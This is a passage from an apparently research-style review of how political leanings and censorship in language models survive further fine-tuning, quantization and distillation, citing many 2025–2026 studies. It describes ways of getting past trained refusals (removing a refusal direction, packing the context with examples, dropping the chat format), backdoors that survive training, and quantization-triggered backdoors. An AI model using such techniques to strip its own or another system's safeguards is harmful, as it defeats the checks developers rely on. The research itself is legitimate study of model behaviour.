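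This political result most resembles elasticity, because unrelated examples did more to weaken the lean that opposed the model's earlier orientation. However, the model saw the unrelated examples in the same training run as the political ones, so they may have limited how much of a lean it learned rather than weakened one it already had.

### Sports teams and a borrowed style

Even fine-tuning data with no political content can change a model's default political stance. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 100 examples each. Every example was a question about the model's favourite sports team, answered with a team name. One copy learned to prefer teams from the American South, and the other learned to prefer teams from coastal states. Terry expected the southern model to become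 more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

To test this, Terry registered nine questions in advance, such as how much the model supports abortion on a scale from 0 to 9. On eight of the nine, the original model gave a single number a probability of at least 95%. Both fine-tuned models spread their answers over more numbers, but the prediction failed because they moved in similar ways, with no clear tilt to either side.

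For instance, both models expressed more support than the original for the right to bear arms, but also for abortion. Both often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, while the original rated it at 5. Both occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1, while the original almost always answered 9.

The models' explanations suggest that these numbers often did not reflect a stable new position. When asked why it had answered 1 on gay marriage, the southern model gave different reasons at different times: that it opposed gay marriage, that it had meant 9, or that marriage equality was a human right. The coastal model was often incoherent. Terry suggests that the fine-tuning may have damaged the models, or simply taught them to express opinions. The original model usually began its explanations with a disclaimer that, as an AI, it had no personal views.

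The experiment shows that a default stance can weaken without a new lean replacing it. But Terry trained only one model on each dataset and asked each question in only one wording. Training another copy on favourite colours would help show whether the sports teams contributed to the result.

Writing style can also carry political associations. In another experiment, a researcher took 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o-mini rated nearly all the rewrites as politically neutral and most of the rest as left-wing. Yet GPT-4.1 became significantly more authoritarian on the Political Compass after training on the rewrites. A smaller shift appeared when half the excerpts kept their original wording.

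The obvious explanation is that GPT-4.1 associated the style with certain politics and adopted some of them. Another is that it learned to give blunter answers, which can change a model's score on a forced-choice test without changing its politics. Its written explanations also shifted, which is some evidence against the second explanation. Training on the tweets of an equally blunt left-wing writer would be a better check.

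### Replacing a preference with encyclopedia articles

Training on enough political text can replace part of a model's default orientation. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) studied how readily models accept a user's argument, which is different from the positions models state themselves. A model might support higher taxes whoever is asking, but still accept an argument more readily from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one.

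In the main experiment, simulated users with different political orientations each debated a model for five turns about statements from the Political Compass. Other language models judged whether the model accepted the user's argument or took it further, either of which counted as "adoption". Users of every orientation argued both for and against each statement. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it because it expands the state. This let the researchers compare how models responded to different political reasoning for the same conclusion.

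The researchers tested four models and found that, on average, they were 13.6 percentage points more likely to adopt a left-wing user's argument than a right-wing user's. To see whether training could change this, they fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on the Wikipedia and Grokipedia versions of 52,304 political articles, using 165 to 172 million tokens. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok.

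| Model | Left-wing advantage originally | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.2 points | 13.1 points | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.3 points | 8.6 points | 0.1 points |

Before statistical adjustment, the Grokipedia version of Qwen3-8B favoured right-wing and especially radical-right users. But the adjusted figure is −1.2, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.5 to +1.0, so it is not clearly different from zero. Grokipedia removed left-wing users' advantage in both models but did not clearly give right-wing users one.

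As a control, Qwen3-32B was trained on Wikipedia alone, and the left-wing advantage fell by 5.7 points, about 40% of the fall after training on Grokipedia. Without this comparison, the whole fall after Grokipedia would have looked like an effect of Grokipedia's politics.

Elbouanani and colleagues trained on articles, but the effect appeared in debates. In the PoliTune experiments, training on posts without matching questions had much less effect, perhaps because it used far less text.

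Their result is also hard to explain with a simple version of elasticity. The fine-tuning text was tiny compared with a typical pretraining set, yet one pass through it removed a well-established preference. The new balance might be just as easy to disturb, but the researchers did not train the models further to test this.

### The closest thing to a direct test

No published experiment seems to have trained a political lean or a habit of neutrality into a model, trained the model further on unrelated material and then measured its politics again. In the closest equivalent, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) taught models to ignore hints in multiple-choice questions, such as "I believe the answer is B". They used four methods of consistency training, which trains a model to respond the same way with and without the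 hint.

This is somewhat similar to political neutrality, because a neutral model should not change its answer to suit a user's views. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reduce covert political bias, so a political version of the experiment should be feasible.

All four methods made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B less likely to follow a misleading hint. Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 125 steps on harmless instruction data, and the models followed hints more often again. The Gemma versions lost 19% to 45% of their improvement, which is a simple retention of 0.55 to 0.81.

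But the original models also followed hints more often after the same fine-tuning, and this general drift accounted for most of the apparent relapse. Once the researchers subtracted it, the remaining loss for every method used on Gemma was too small to distinguish from random variation, so controlled retention was close to 1. The largest remaining loss on Llama was 16%, and its uncertainty interval also included zero.

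That is encouraging but limited evidence for durability, because the intervals were wide and 125 steps is a short round of training. The harmless data also came from the same source file as some of the data for one of the four methods. Some of the tuned models deteriorated more than the original did on types of hint that were absent from the consistency training.

The experiment also bears on Tam's argument that neutrality is fragile because a partisan structure remains inside the model. Gupta and colleagues had identified a small group of attention heads that carry a hint's influence to the answer. After consistency training, they reset these heads to the values the heads would have had without the hint, which corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors. The model was therefore still using the old mechanism, yet harmless fine-tuning did not clearly bring the old behaviour back. A partisan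 direction could likewise survive in a model without making it likely to return to partisan answers.

The researchers had always placed the hint before the question in training. When they moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the unwanted behaviour. Someone who fine-tuned these models and then tested them only with hints at the end could easily mistake a gap that was already there for relapse. Durability tests of political tuning would have the same problem if the tuning worked only in certain formats.

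### Whether easy installation means easy removal

A few hundred slanted examples can displace much of an assistant's default stance, and the new stance is probably just as easy to reverse deliberately. Chen and colleagues could move Llama-2-7B left or right on some topics with only 100 question-and-answer pairs, so a few opposing examples might well undo a lean created this way.

Training on opposing political examples directly counters a model's installed lean, but unrelated training, such as on instructions for resetting a password, may not affect it at all. The experiments on drift and replacement show that new training can replace an old stance, but none of them tests how long the new stance lasts.

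Research on other behaviours suggests that later fine-tuning could either undo a political orientation or leave it in place. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) cites work in which material a model had apparently unlearned came back after harmless fine-tuning. It also cites work in which backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger, survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training designed to remove them. A backdoor may survive because ordinary training data seldom contain the trigger, so nothing in the data corrects the behaviour.

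A political lean might survive customer-service training because customers rarely ask about abortion or immigration. But every customer-service reply has a tone and implies a type of speaker, and both seem able to affect a model's politics. A habit of not answering political questions may be less likely to last, because ordinary chat training rewards a model for answering questions and can loosen political censorship in Chinese models.

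A researcher could test directly for political relapse by giving GPT-4.1 a right lean and then training it on the answers in Graham and colleagues' balanced finance data. Those answers barely moved the original model, so a large move back to the left would be good evidence of relapse rather than ordinary drift.

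## Political silence in Chinese models and what undoes it

Some Chinese developers train their models to avoid or distort topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, then publish the weights. This creates a natural experiment, because outsiders can train the models further and have tried to remove the suppression. However, they can't calculate exactly how much of the suppression remains, because they have no copy of the same assistant without it.

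China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods can serve censors. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, adds that developers must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and that a model may refuse no more than 5% of harmless prompts, so a developer can't comply by making it refuse everything.

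### Refusal, deflection and the official line

*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compares how Chinese and non-Chinese models answered 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, wrote shorter answers and made more factual errors. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so general differences in quality can't fully explain it.

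The form of the suppression varies with the language and the developer. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models deflected in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, for example by sending the user to official channels, but in only 2% of those in English. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) had people review four models' answers to sensitive questions in Chinese, 32 from each model. The reviewers found propaganda in 94% of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and in none from Zhipu's GLM-4-9B, which answered accurately 88% of the time.

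Counting only refusals can make political suppression appear to be wearing off. Qwen3-8B, released in April 2025, refused 4 of Frank's 16 most provocative Chinese prompts. Two Qwen3.5 models released in February 2026 refused none of them, but scored 5 out of 5 for following the official line. A language model assigned those scores, and Frank found that language models label answers as politically evasive two to three times as often as people do. The trend is also based on four models from one company.

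Newer models still showed suppression in mid-2026. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving benign claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. Ten of the 19 models tested had a gap of less than 10 points between the two rates.

### Signs that the facts remain

Evidence suggests that a model that gives a false answer about Tiananmen has often still learned the true one. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that Qwen3 models occasionally answer sensitive questions correctly. GLM-Z1-9B gave Frank detailed and accurate answers to 32 sensitive questions in English, then refused to discuss some of the same topics in Chinese.

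Qwen3-32B can also recognize its own false answers. When Casademunt and colleagues presented the answers as another model's, it classified them as truthful or untruthful with 86% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model from OpenAI, scored 92%.

Frank argues that training leaves a model's knowledge in place and adds a policy for when to express it, much as Tam argues about partisanship. Frank's attempt to remove that policy is weaker evidence than it first appears. Deleting a political-sensitivity direction from the activations of three models raised the number of accurate answers only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and one of the three, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, isn't a Chinese model. In a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the deletion stopped the refusals but seems to have damaged the knowledge too, since the model substituted events such as Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen.

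There may also be two sources of suppression to remove. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found that Qwen2.5's base and tuned versions differed unusually strongly on China-sensitive topics, while a Llama-2 pair did not. This suggests that much of the suppression was added after pretraining. But Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, point out that a model can also acquire a slant from training text that censors have altered or thinned out. Undoing the later training would not remove that slant.

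### Ninety questions and 1,500 facts

Casademunt and colleagues tested how much suppressed information they could recover from the models without teaching it to them. They had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including Falun Gong, Tibet, COVID and Xi Jinping. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and the researchers kept the 100 with the lowest accuracy scores. They used 10 to tune their methods and 90 to test them.

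To build an answer key, they collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini and split them into separate factual claims. They kept claims that appeared at least three times and passed a check by another model, Gemini 3 Flash. This left more than 1,500 facts. For example, one fact for the question of why the Chinese authorities detained the dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2008 is that he helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms.

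The researchers collected ten answers per question from Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They scored the answers individually and as a pool of ten. In the pooled results, a fact counts as recovered if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. Pooling shows what someone could learn by asking the same question repeatedly, but an ordinary user usually sees only one answer.

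| Method | Qwen3-32B: recovered | Qwen3-32B: contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: recovered | Qwen3-VL-8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| System prompt asking for truthful answers | 76.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
| Removal of the refusal direction | 85.7% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| 16 truthful answers placed in the context | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuning on general honesty data | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |
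| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 97.8% | 0.8% | 97.8% | 0.8% |

The honesty data was unrelated to Chinese politics. In the set that worked best, the model had already given an answer, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The user then asked whether that answer was fully honest and unbiased, and the example ended with a frank reply. Perplexity instead trained R1-1776, its version of DeepSeek-R1, on the suppressed topics themselves.

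The honesty data contained none of the 1,500 facts, so the additional facts must have come from what the model had already learned. The model also didn't need to imitate a Western one, since data written by Qwen models generally worked better than data written by Claude.

If we use GPT-4.1 mini as a stand-in for an uncensored Qwen, we can roughly estimate that 35% of the suppression survived the honesty training in the 8B model and 71% in the 32B model. The true figures could be lower, since the small Qwen may never have learned everything GPT-4.1 mini did.

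Honesty training might also make answers longer, so that they include more facts on any subject. Longer answers can't explain the whole improvement in the 8B model, because the share of facts it contradicted fell by more than half. But a user who asked only once would still often have been misled, since 37% of the model's answers contained at least one false claim after the training, down from 45% before.

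### Three larger models

Casademunt and colleagues then tried their two best prompting techniques on DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. One technique put 16 truthful answers in the context, and the other dropped the usual chat format.

| Model | Facts recovered normally | With 16 answers in the context | Without the chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 92.0% | 86.7% |
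| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 87.4% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 67.2% | 80.5% |

Unusual prompts also weakened the suppression in these much larger models. The researchers could not fine-tune models this large, so the evidence about later training comes only from the two smaller Qwen models. No technique eliminated false answers from any model. Even with the 16 examples, 31% of Qwen3.5-397B's individual answers contained a false claim, compared with 3.9% of GPT-4.1 mini's.

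### Why ordinary instruction data might loosen censorship

Fine-tuning on Alpaca, the general-purpose instruction set that moved Llama-2-7B somewhat to the left, also made the Qwen models more truthful. Such general-purpose training is closer to what a business might do than honesty training is. But the benefit disappeared when the researchers kept Alpaca's questions and replaced its answers with ones written by DeepSeek-V3.2. They describe the result as a decrease in honesty in their main discussion, but as close to the starting level in an appendix. Both Alpaca comparisons used only the ten development questions, so even the direction of a small change is uncertain.

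Casademunt and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the improvement:

- Further training partly erases the censorship.
- Data that teach a model to follow instructions also encourage honesty.
- Alpaca's original answers, which came from a Western model, lead the Qwen models to adopt "non-Chinese values".

The DeepSeek version is a problem for the first two explanations in their simplest form, because it was also further training and taught the model to follow instructions. The third fits the contrast better and resembles the suggestion by Graham and colleagues that a model infers what kind of person wrote its training answers. On that account, Alpaca replaced part of the model's orientation instead of wearing it away. But this account can't explain the success of honesty data that Qwen models wrote themselves.

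*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* argues that in safety tuning, the amount of training matters less than how unfamiliar the answers are. If that also holds for political tuning, erasure remains possible, because Alpaca's answers may have been more unfamiliar to Qwen than DeepSeek's were. To separate style from values, researchers could have an uncensored model write answers in DeepSeek's style and a censored model write them in Alpaca's.

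If any unfamiliar text erodes suppression, a company that fine-tunes a Chinese model on its own customer-service records may loosen the suppression by accident. If the improvement depends instead on a Western author's values or on lessons in honesty, those records may leave the suppression intact.

### Unrelated conversation in the context

The 16 answers in the context were the model's own truthful replies to questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They were meant to set an example of honesty, but this seems to explain only part of their effect, because random chat replies also made Qwen3-32B notably more truthful. The benefit shrank when the researchers used 32 examples instead of 16.

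Casademunt and colleagues suggest that filling the context with earlier conversation weakens the model's censorship, perhaps because the censorship training mainly covered single questions. That training may have acted mostly on a conversation's first few turns, much as Qi and colleagues found that refusal training acts mostly on a reply's first few words. As with any prompt, the weakening should end when a new chat begins.

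A test that opens a new conversation for every question may overstate how much suppression a user meets after an hour of chatting. Researchers who tested a model in new conversations before fine-tuning and in long ones afterwards could mistake the effect of the context for relapse.

Directly asking for truthfulness did much less. Telling the 8B model to act as a neutral encyclopedia left its pooled recovery almost unchanged, and its refusal rate rose from 18% to 35%.

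### What the choice of questions hides

The way the researchers chose their questions may make the censorship look weaker than it is. They ranked the original 960 questions by giving a false answer 0, a refusal 50 and a correct answer 100, then kept the lowest-scoring questions. A question that Qwen3-32B always refused would have landed in the middle of the ranking and been dropped. The remaining questions drew many false answers, often mixed with some true ones.

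Casademunt and colleagues preferred such questions because they were studying honesty more than refusal. They expected that removing the refusal direction would easily undo most of the censorship on questions that a model always refuses. But they did not test this, and a model that stops refusing can still answer falsely.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 ease the concern somewhat, because its answers played no part in the selection. Across ten ordinary answers per question, 49% of the facts never came up. With the 16 examples in the context, that share fell to 4%. The technique therefore recovered facts that the model had consistently left out, as well as ones it sometimes included.

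### When there is no hidden answer

*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026), a study of Taiwan, suggests that restoring suppressed facts and changing a political position are different tasks. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, compared Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a version from which another developer had removed the refusal direction. Both models judged pairs of opposing statements. One statement in each pair matched the documented record of 1989 or the constitutional position of Taiwan's government, and the other matched Beijing's position. Scores run from −1, for consistent agreement with Beijing, to +1.

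| Subject and script | Original model | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1989, Traditional Chinese | +0.09 | +0.52 |
| 1989, Simplified Chinese | −0.01 | +0.42 |
| 1989, English | +0.06 | +0.67 |
| Taiwan's status, Traditional Chinese | −0.07 | +0.20 |
| Taiwan's status, Simplified Chinese | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Taiwan's status, English | −0.15 | +0.20 |

The original model refused in 23 of its 27 answers to open questions about 1989, and the edited model never refused. The edited model also became much more likely to distinguish the fact that the army fired on civilians from a denial of it. It still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, with a probability of 77% in Traditional characters, 98% in Simplified characters and 80% in English. It also kept using official Chinese names for the events of 1989 as its own.

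Both models were heavily compressed, only three pairs concerned 1989, and the edit was not a round of later training. The comparison still shows that a model can keep much of its political lean after it stops being silent on political topics.

Such a lean does not necessarily mean that training has suppressed an opposite view. Ko found a similar pattern in Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a model from the US company NVIDIA. Its probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic was 91% in Simplified characters, which mainland China uses, and 6% in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan. In a sample of 740,000 web documents, Simplified text about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as Traditional text did. The model may have learned the two positions from different bodies of text, in which case neither is a real view that training concealed.

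The recovery of censored facts is only a limited guide to how political leans will change. Honesty training that never mentions China can work against censorship because the official account conflicts with facts the model has learned. Facts alone don't settle whether to raise taxes, so there is no reason to expect a right-leaning model to move left as it becomes more honest, although it might start to mention evidence that its tuning had taught it to leave out.

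Training on ordinary chat data also teaches a model to answer questions, which works against censorship, but the data rarely contradict a political view, such as one on taxes. A political lean may therefore last longer than the ease with which Casademunt and colleagues loosened Chinese censorship suggests.

How long neutrality lasts may depend on how the model stays neutral. Declining to answer is much like suppression, and the same ordinary data could weaken it. Convovo's test suggests that a consistent preference can lie behind such refusals, but a preference is different from a suppressed fact. A model that explains both sides already answers the question, so training that rewards direct answers conflicts less with what it does. It could still become less balanced if the new examples reward short answers that choose a side.

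## What quantization does to political tuning

Quantization rounds a model's weights without training it on new examples, so if the model's politics change, the cause is numerical error.

### Rounding to a grid

Suppose a quantized model can store only multiples of 0.01, and one of its weights was 0.123 before political tuning. If tuning raised the weight to 0.124, both values round to 0.12 and the change disappears. If tuning raised it to 0.127, the new value rounds to 0.13, so the change grows from 0.004 to 0.01.

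Fewer bits mean wider steps between the permitted values. A common method replaces each weight w with

s × round(w / s),

where the step s is the largest weight in a group, ignoring its sign, divided by the largest whole number the format can hold. That number is 127 for 8 bits and 7 for 4 bits, so 4-bit steps are about 18 times as wide.

Across many weights, the losses and gains tend to cancel. Suppose the weights lie evenly between the grid points and tuning raises each of them by 0.001. About one weight in ten crosses a rounding boundary and jumps by a full 0.01, while the other nine stay where they were. The average change is still 0.001. More generally, for a change δ smaller than the step,

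average change after rounding = (δ / s) × s = δ,

with a standard deviation of √(δ(s − δ)) for each weight.

In the example, the standard deviation of the rounding error is 0.003, three times the change. But an answer depends on many weights. If 10,000 of them push it in the same direction, their changes add up to 10, while the rounding errors add up to about 0.3 if they are independent. Political tuning can therefore survive quantization even when most of the individual changes disappear.

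The remaining noise can still break a behaviour that tuning has barely established. Rounding errors also fail to cancel if the original weights are already exactly on the grid. A weight that tuning raised from 0.12 to 0.124 rounds back to 0.12. Every other change smaller than half a step is also lost, and none is rounded up to compensate.

### A writing style that rounding removed

Something like this may have happened in an experiment at the Chinese company Tencent. In *DAQ*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) started with DeepSeek-V3, whose developer publishes its weights in FP8, an 8-bit format. They converted the weights to 16 bits, fine-tuned the model on a small set of conversations in a distinctive style, and then converted it back to FP8 in several ways. They scored each version from 0 to 2 on style and on general ability. The retention figures are calculated by applying the simple formula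 to their style scores.

| Version | Style | Retention | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 0.215 | 0 | 1.501 |
| Tuned, 16-bit | 1.709 | 1 | 1.438 |
| Tuned, standard FP8 with a step size for each block of weights | 1.081 | 0.58 | 1.491 |
| Tuned, standard FP8 with a step size for each channel | 1.323 | 0.74 | 1.501 |
| Tuned, FP8 with step sizes chosen to reduce rounding error | 0.260 | 0.03 | 1.571 |
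| Tuned, FP8 with step sizes chosen to preserve the tuning | 1.761 | 1.03 | 1.438 |

Reducing the rounding error removed almost all of the style. The grid that fits the tuned weights most closely may be nearly the same as the original model's grid, so rounding would return most weights to where they were before tuning. Yu and colleagues explain more generally that a method designed only to reproduce the weights accurately will preserve their large original part better than the small part that tuning added.

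The version in the last row used step sizes chosen to keep as many weight changes as possible in their original direction. It preserved the whole style but requires a copy of the original weights. General ability hardly suffered in any version, so a routine quality check would have missed the loss of style.

The experiment covers one model and one small dataset, and it did not test politics. Yu and colleagues expect the greatest risk where tuning changes the weights only slightly, which may happen with little data, a low learning rate or LoRA. PoliTune, for example, used LoRA and fewer than 3,000 comparisons for each political side. However, a company can quantize only the original weights and keep the LoRA correction in a separate file at higher precision, so that rounding doesn't change it.

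### Perplexity's uncensored model

The clearest political case is R1-1776, the version of DeepSeek-R1 that the US AI search company Perplexity trained to stop censoring topics that are politically sensitive in China. Perplexity's page for the full model, *r1 1776*, lists 671 billion parameters in a 16-bit format. Perplexity also released a 70-billion-parameter version built on Meta's Llama 3.3.

Perplexity used human annotators and language models to judge how likely a model was to evade sensitive questions or give sanitized answers. According to Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, the smaller model's censorship score fell from 80.53 to 0.2 after the tuning, while its math and reasoning results stayed about the same.

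Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, then tested the 70B model without a fixed list of questions. They started the model's reasoning with a phrase such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes" and let it continue. After removing duplicate topics, they had the model write six requests about each remaining one. A topic counted as refused if the model declined to write or answer at least half of them. They used each refused topic as a starting point for finding more, and another language model grouped the results.

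The 8-bit version refused questions in ten politically sensitive topic clusters, including Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system, while the 16-bit version refused none of them. When asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit model described the protests. The 8-bit model skipped its reasoning and gave a stock refusal, much as DeepSeek's own 70B model does. This suggests that the old behaviour had returned and that the model was not simply damaged.

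Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship in Perplexity's official API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service ran a quantized model, although the company had evaluated an unquantized one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

This is stronger evidence of political relapse than anything in the fine-tuning experiments, because the tuning deliberately changed a political behaviour and the earlier behaviour came back. But the number of clusters doesn't show how much of the tuning disappeared, because a cluster counts as refused whether the model declines half of the requests or all of them.

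### Why the refusals may have returned

Samuel Marks, an AI safety researcher, guessed in *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing* that Perplexity had fine-tuned the model in a 16-bit format and that the mechanism the model had learned for not refusing was brittle, so the numerical error from quantization broke it.

People replying to Marks suggested that the fine-tuning might have moved the weights by less than a quantization step, so that rounding undid it. One noted that DeepSeek had trained R1 in FP8, which might have helped the weights return to their earlier values. That could matter for the full R1-1776, but it doesn't explain the result for the 70B model, which started from Llama's weights rather than R1's.

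Nobody has established the mechanism. A first step would be to compare how far fine-tuning moved the weights with the size of the quantization step. Another test would be to add random noise, as large as the rounding error, to the 16-bit weights. If the refusals returned, the learned behaviour would be brittle in the way Marks suggested. If they did not, rounding probably did something more specific, such as moving the weights back towards the censored model.

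As a further control, researchers could quantize a model that never had the censorship, such as Llama 3.3 itself, to check whether 8-bit rounding alone makes a model refuse more political questions.

### Questionnaires that show little change

Ordinary political tests show a much smaller effect. Debevc and colleagues ran their eight Gemma and Qwen models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and concluded that quantization was "overall not a significant factor" in the models' Political Compass scores.

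Their statistics suggest that quantization had a small effect. Among the four largest models, the effect was statistically significant on both axes, except for the social score of Qwen3-32B (p = 0.054). But each model had 5,400 test configurations, enough to make even a trivial difference significant. The share of answers that used an outer option and the share that pointed in a given political direction each changed by no more than 5 percentage points across the three levels.

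*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* used 4-bit models in its main experiments and, as a smaller check, repeated some of them on Llama-3.2-1B with and without quantization. Fine-tuning shifted the scores in both versions, which makes it less likely that the drift after neutral fine-tuning was only a product of quantization. The check tested whether the same factors mattered in both versions, but not whether quantizing a model moved its score.

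Neither study tuned a model toward a political orientation and then quantized it. Debevc and colleagues tested the models' default orientations, which may be more durable than one learned from a few hundred examples. In the other study, the researchers fine-tuned models that were already in 4-bit form, so the rounding came before the tuning and could not have erased it.

The missing experiment is to quantize a politically tuned model and its untuned copy, then retest both. It would take fairly little compute, because quantization requires no further training.

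### Answers that change while the average stays still

Research also finds that quantization has modest average effects on social bias, such as stereotyping or unequal treatment of groups. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) used 13 benchmarks and found that quantization could reduce toxic language and did not significantly change sentiment, but slightly increased stereotyping and unfairness when models generated text, especially under heavy compression.

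Such averages can hide many changes in individual answers. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, quantized ten models, each in five ways, and compared every answer before and after. On two tests with fixed answer options, 13% to 14% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. On a test with multi-turn conversations, 21% switched. Another language model judged the written answers and overcounted changes on some tests, so the fixed-option figures are more reliable.

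The same could happen on a political questionnaire if equal numbers of answers moved left and right. The two shares that Debevc and colleagues tracked might not show it either, because they are also averages over many questions.

Hua and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty was a good guide to which answers quantization would change. Across the tests, 10% to 20% of answers changed when the model was uncertain, compared with less than 2% on most tests when it was confident. On one test, the models were almost certain to choose an option such as "can't tell", and fewer than 1% of those answers changed.

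The researchers also used preference tuning to make a model less certain before quantizing it, and quantization then changed more of its answers. They caution that the tuning may have altered more than the model's certainty. Still, the result suggests that quantization could leave a firmly established habit of declining to take sides intact but might undo tuning that leaves a model uncertain of its answer. A developer could check for this weakness before quantizing by measuring how much probability the tuned model still gives its old answer.

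Simple rounding to 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the overall bias measures, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods. An 8-bit format is therefore safer on average, but not in every case, as R1-1776 shows. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

### How both findings can be true

A small numerical change can have a large effect on refusals if the model is close to a threshold. Suppose a model gives a 55% probability to an opening that leads to an answer and 45% to one that leads to a refusal. If it always writes the most probable opening, it answers every time. If rounding then moves 7 percentage points from the first opening to the second, it refuses every time.

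The same disturbance could leave a questionnaire average unchanged if it pushed some answers left and others right. Debevc and colleagues' main test counted only the four permitted answers, so it would also miss a refusal.

The threshold explanation doesn't fit R1-1776 perfectly. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that gave a refusal a 45% probability would refuse often in normal use. But Perplexity found almost no censorship in the 16-bit version. Rounding may therefore have changed the model a lot on these topics, which would fit the idea that it undid much of the tuning. The change could still be hard to see in an average that also covered taxes, crime and many other subjects.

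### Testing the version that people use

Someone can also deliberately build a model whose political slant shifts once it is compressed, as Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) show in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*. A buyer who checks only the full-precision version would miss such a shift, as Perplexity missed an accidental one.

Rager and colleagues call for audits across the whole deployment pipeline. For political tuning, that means testing the exact files and settings users will receive, and testing again when a supplier changes the precision or the quantization method. The number of bits alone is not a sufficient description, because retention in the Tencent experiment ranged from 0.03 to 1.03 across quantized versions that all used the same 8-bit format.

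Quantization can also change how models rank on bias, so buyers who choose the least biased model at full precision may not get the least biased one after quantization. On the multi-turn conversation test, Hua and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 3B rose from fifth place to first after 4-bit quantization, while Llama 3.2 1B fell from second to fourth.

The test should include the topics the tuning was meant to change. For R1-1776, asking the 8-bit model a short list of questions about Taiwan, Tiananmen and human rights before release would probably have exposed the problem.

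## Whether a student model inherits its teacher's politics

Distillation, unlike quantization, trains a separate model, the student, on text that the tuned model wrote. If that text includes political answers, the student can copy them. If it contains only arithmetic or code, the student might still pick up a political lean from statistical patterns that no reader would notice, which is called subliminal learning. Deleting the political answers from the student's training data can prevent copying, but it would not necessarily stop subliminal learning.

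### Thirty answers about Taiwan

In many of the political fine-tuning experiments already described, the student model learned to copy answers that another language model, the teacher, had written. Researchers had usually told the teacher which side to argue for, so the results don't show whether a student picks up its teacher's default politics.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested this in *R1dacted* with DeepSeek-R1's answers about Taiwan. They mixed up to 30 of R1's censored answers into 1,000 reasoning examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined set, and asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan. When trained with 30 censored answers, the student gave censored replies to 191 of the questions (95.5%). With ten, it did so for 82%, or 98.5% when the researchers replaced each of R1's censored answers with the same stock refusal.

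The censorship also spread to other topics that are sensitive in China. On science questions, the student more often answered without reasoning first. Its benchmark results were barely affected, however. It solved 81.2% of the problems on a mathematics test, compared with 84.6% for a student trained without the censored answers, and did slightly better than that student on a test of graduate-level science.

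The student was itself a Chinese model that already tended to follow the official line, so the 30 answers may have strengthened an existing habit. An American model might need more examples to learn the same behaviour.

### Traits carried by lists of numbers

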